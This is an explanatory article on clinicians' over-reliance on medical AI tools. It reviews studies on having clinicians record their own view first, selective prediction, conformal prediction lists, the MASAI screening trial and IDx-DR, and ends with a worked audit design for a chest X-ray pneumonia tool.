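Recalibration makes the confidence score more accurate, but it doesn't improve the tool's ranking of patients or give a doctor more time to check its advice. It also doesn't stop people from deferring to the tool. In Li and colleagues' experiment, lay people who saw confidence scores that matched the AI's real accuracy still followed 28% of its wrong advice.

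### Recording the clinician's view first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of asking clinicians for their view before showing them the AI's. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, while the other eight recorded their own answers first and could change them after seeing the AI's.

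| | AI shown from the start | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings reported when the AI flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

*Only findings on which radiologists were expected to agree.

The AI flagged findings with a confidence score of 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of findings that scored just below this cut-off and 48% of those just above it. The share also rose among radiologists who did not see the AI from the start, from 25% to 40%, which suggests that findings above the cut-off were somewhat easier to see. The flag itself therefore probably accounts for about half of the 28-point increase.

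Recording their own view before seeing the AI's results protected the radiologists from some bad advice, but it also made them ignore good advice. They then changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, although the AI was more accurate than they were (94% compared with 90%). Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, and the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with a slightly different result, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after working through each written case. Those who consulted it first scored 85%, while those who consulted it second scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing its answer. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis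 and next steps.

The AI alone scored 90% on these cases according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section, so seeing its answers early mostly helped. The trial did not plant errors in those answers, so it shows little about whether seeing them before or after forming a view better protects patients when the AI is wrong. Forming a view first added about a minute per case, but the difference was not statistically significant.

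Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw in their design. Physicians pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced its analysis, which was supposed to be independent. Software that records a clinician's view should withhold it from the model until the model has given its own answer.

Having clinicians form their own view before they see the tool's output therefore makes most sense where they are already good at the task, or where nobody knows how accurate the tool is locally. If the tool is clearly better than the clinicians, they may lose more accuracy by keeping their first answers than they gain by avoiding the tool's errors.

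### Asking for reasons and reviewing errors

If doctors had to give a reason for accepting the tool's advice as well as for refusing it, agreeing would no longer be the easier choice, but this can take a lot of time. The doctor in the earlier example, who refuses eight of 40 drafted orders, would spend 80 minutes writing reasons instead of 16.

In a quicker version, the doctor gives reasons for only four of the 32 acceptances, chosen at random, which brings the total to 24 minutes. The doctor learns which four only after accepting, so has some incentive to check them all. Each reason should include a fact about the patient that didn't come from the tool, because "agree with AI" doesn't show that the doctor checked anything. Busy doctors may still develop stock phrases or have a language model write the reasons.

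Fogliato and colleagues cite studies in which people relied less on an AI's advice and performed better, but took longer, when they had to request the advice or wait for it to load. These results suggest that adding friction can work. Asking for a written reason is a different kind of friction, so a hospital should test whether it changes decisions before making it permanent.

Hospitals can also review cases in which the tool was wrong and check whether the clinician noticed. They shouldn't rely on complaints and deaths to find these cases. Errors that a clinician caught seldom lead to either, so the review would make staff look less careful than they are. A random sample avoids this but takes more work.

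Showing staff the tool's mistakes may make them more careful, but it could also make them reject good advice. Participants in a study by Li and colleagues did this after a warning and practice with feedback. A department that discusses the tool's errors should therefore also show staff how often the tool was right in similar cases.

### Withholding doubtful outputs

In selective prediction, the tool withholds outputs that are probably wrong and leaves those decisions to the clinician. Developers often test it by combining old AI predictions with decisions that clinicians made alone, which assumes that a clinician who gets no prediction behaves as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that it did not fully hold.

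The participants were 259 clinicians in nine US states, who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure based on 45 real patients. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For every patient, they decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A randomly chosen 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the software replaced 28 of its 135 predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Nearly all of those 28 predictions were wrong.

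| Decisions on the 28 predictions | Without AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| No treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The wrong predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them restored 5. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatment was significant.

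A hospital that already shows every prediction would gain from withholding the wrong ones, because withholding them cut unnecessary treatment by 14 points and hardly changed missed treatment. A hospital without AI that adopted such a tool would leave 11 more patients untreated in every 100 who have the condition. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment can do more harm than an unnecessary one.

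When the AI withheld its prediction for pneumonia, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions the AI still showed predictions for. The 78 clinicians who had used decision support before did equally well without AI and with withheld predictions, at 61%, while the others fell from 64% without AI to 55% with withheld predictions. This suggests that training might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

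The experiment gave selective prediction an advantage that no real tool has, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real tool must estimate which of its outputs are wrong, often from its own confidence score. If that score is inflated, the tool will keep showing errors. In the earlier example of inflated scores, 120 of the tool's 280 errors had a confidence of 95%, so a rule that withheld only low-scoring outputs would have shown all 120.

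Some tools instead look for cases unlike those they trained on. *PolypSAM-Open* (Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues, 2026) describes one for colonoscopy that measures how far an image is from a typical polyp image. It distinguished polyps from 590 images of surgical instruments with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard version. That could stop the software from outlining a pair of forceps as a polyp. But a tool can also be wrong about a familiar-looking image, and the study did not test how doctors respond when the software rejects an image.

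### Lists with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the clinician a list of possible answers instead of a single one. The hospital chooses a coverage rate, such as 90%, and the method makes the lists long enough that at least 90% of them should contain the right answer.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. For each patient, it notes the percentage the model gave to the true diagnosis, then ranks the patients by that percentage. If the 90th highest is 15%, the tool lists every diagnosis that gets at least 15% for a new patient. The network described earlier gave pneumonia 67%, heart failure 24% and chronic lung disease 9%, so its list would contain pneumonia and heart failure.

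The guarantee comes from counting. If the new patient is like the other 99, the percentage for their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, and in that case the true diagnosis is on the list. In general, with *n* past patients and an accepted miss rate *α*, the cut-off is the percentage in place (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up, and

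P(right answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − *α*

This works even if the model's percentages are badly calibrated, which makes it attractive for tools with unvalidated scores. But poor percentages produce longer lists, which are useless if they include every possible diagnosis.

The guarantee fails if the new patients differ from the past ones, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner or a different disease has become common. It also holds only on average across patients. Suppose 900 patients have common diseases and 855 of their lists are right, while 100 have rare diseases and 45 of their lists are right. Overall coverage is 90%, but a doctor treating someone with a rare disease would get a wrong list more often than not.

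Short lists can also mislead. Suppose the tool lists all three possible diagnoses for 400 patients and just one for the other 600. The long lists always include the correct diagnosis, so the tool reaches 90% coverage overall even if only 500 of the 600 single diagnoses (83%) are correct. A doctor who takes "90% coverage" to mean that a single diagnosis is 90% certain would trust it too much. A hospital can check coverage separately for single diagnoses and for important groups of patients, but this requires more patients with known outcomes.

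### Letting the tool decide openly

All these measures assume that a clinician's check is worth having. That depends on how many errors the clinician catches and how many they add. With *e*, *c* and *f* again standing for the tool's error rate, the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs overridden, checking reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a tool is wrong on 2% of cases, and clinicians catch 30% of its errors but override 1% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases they fix six errors and add about ten. Their review takes time and makes the results slightly worse, unless the six errors are much more serious than the ten. It may then be better to give the tool authority openly and test what happens.

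The MASAI breast-screening trial tested a limited version of this. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The score determined whether a woman got a second reader, but a radiologist still looked at every scan. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

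The first analysis checked safety in about 80,000 women, according to Sánchez. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) later reported the cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

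| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the trial, radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. The main test was whether AI support would raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The estimate was a 12% fall, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The AI passed narrowly, because the top of that interval was just under the 20% limit.

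Screening found 76 extra cancers, but the figures imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers may have been found years earlier, which could save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, and those women would have had treatment they didn't need. Longer follow-up should help show how many fall into each group.

MASAI has a great advantage over tests of advice because it measured what happened to the women. If radiologists relied too much on the AI's marks, the results already include the consequences, so nobody has to estimate *c* to know whether the whole arrangement worked.

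But the results apply to one version of the software and one reading rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of a screening model gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. Even an update that looks like an improvement can therefore change which women get a second reader. How a hospital uses the saved time matters too. In a *Lancet* news release quoted by AJMC, Gommers said that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload and free them for other clinical tasks. A department that filled the time with more scans per radiologist would be working under different conditions from the trial's.

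The AI can also be allowed to prompt extra human review but not to reduce it. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a joint discussion even if neither had noticed anything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. This approach keeps the radiologists' opinions independent, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings they do.

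Screening for diabetic eye disease goes further, because no specialist has to read the images before the patient gets a result. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina in primary care clinics and refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. Before the test, they set minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

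IDx-DR still missed about one in eight patients with the disease it screens for. This is easier to accept in eye screening than in emergency care, because the disease usually develops slowly and the next screening may catch it. An unnecessary referral takes up a specialist appointment. A sepsis model whose alerts are mostly false would be a poor candidate for the same authority.

Openly authorising a tool to make decisions means answering questions that everyone can avoid while it is labelled advisory. Liu and Liu propose an "autonomy safety case", a document that links a tool's authority to evidence from the setting where it is used and to the remaining risks. They also want the tool to lose some or all of its authority if the conditions that evidence depends on no longer hold.

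| | Advisory label | Open authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients? | Clinicians can judge case by case | The limits are set in advance |
| What evidence? | Often the tool's accuracy alone | Results of the whole arrangement, against a minimum set beforehand |
| What if the tool can't give an answer? | The clinician decides | A specific person or service takes over |
| Who answers for an error? | Usually the clinician who signed | Hospital and maker agree before use |
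| What if the software changes? | Staff may not notice | Someone checks whether the evidence still applies |

Few hospitals could run a trial as large as MASAI. A hospital can use evidence from elsewhere if its patients, software and staffing are similar, and then monitor its own results. Many tools have no such evidence yet, and a hospital using one still has to find out whether clinicians are really making the decisions.

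### An audit for one hospital tool

Consider a tool that reads chest X-rays in an emergency department and flags pneumonia when its score is at least 50%. Doctors are meant to decide for themselves whether to prescribe antibiotics. The hospital needs these records for each case:

- the tool's output, score and software version, and when the doctor saw them
- whether the doctor opened the X-ray before deciding, and how long they spent on it
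- the doctor's decision, and how many patients were waiting at the time
- a later diagnosis by two reviewers who see neither the tool's output nor the treatment, since either could influence them

For a random half of the cases, the software prompts the doctor for a one-click decision before it shows its output. In the other half, doctors use the tool as usual. The hospital learns what doctors would have done without the advice, and no patient loses the benefit of it.

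The most important comparison covers only the cases in which the tool was wrong. The hospital compares how often the doctors' first decisions were right in one half with how often their final decisions were right in the other. A large drop means the tool is turning correct decisions into wrong ones. If doctors are mostly wrong even before they see the output, the cases are probably hard.

The hospital should also compare patients who scored just below 50% with those just above. Their risks are nearly the same, so a big jump in prescriptions at the cut-off suggests that doctors are following the flag rather than their own assessment of the patient. Comparing busy shifts with quiet ones, and the first months with later ones, would show whether doctors rely on the tool more under pressure or over time.

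Two hospitals might get these hypothetical results from a tool that is right in 90% of cases:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong: doctor right before seeing the output | 70% | 70% |
| Tool wrong: doctor right in usual use | 66% | 20% |
| Tool right: doctor right in usual use | 92% | 97% |
| All cases: doctor right in usual use | 89% | 89% |
| Antibiotics at scores of 45–49% and 50–54% | 40% and 46% | 20% and 85% |
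| Doctor opened the X-ray before accepting the output | 95% | 30% |

The tool is still advisory at hospital 1 but now makes the decisions at hospital 2. Doctors at hospital 2 could have spotted most of the tool's errors, but they usually adopted them. In most cases they hadn't looked at the X-ray, so they had no basis for rejecting the tool's output. Total accuracy doesn't show this difference between the hospitals, because hospital 2's doctors offset the extra errors by accepting more of the correct outputs.

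The audit takes a lot of work. With 50 tool errors in each half, the margin of error on hospital 2's 50-point drop would be about 17 points either way. Finding those 100 errors with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time means reviewing about 1,000 cases, which takes more than 330 hours of reviewer time if two reviewers each spend ten minutes per case. A smaller audit could still detect a drop as large as hospital 2's, but not a modest one.

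Hospital 2's patients are no worse off on average than hospital 1's, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that hospital 2 should switch the tool off. It could give doctors time to look at the X-rays again, or seek authority for the tool to decide, with the evidence and safeguards that this requires. Until it does one of these, it is treating these patients in a way nobody has approved.
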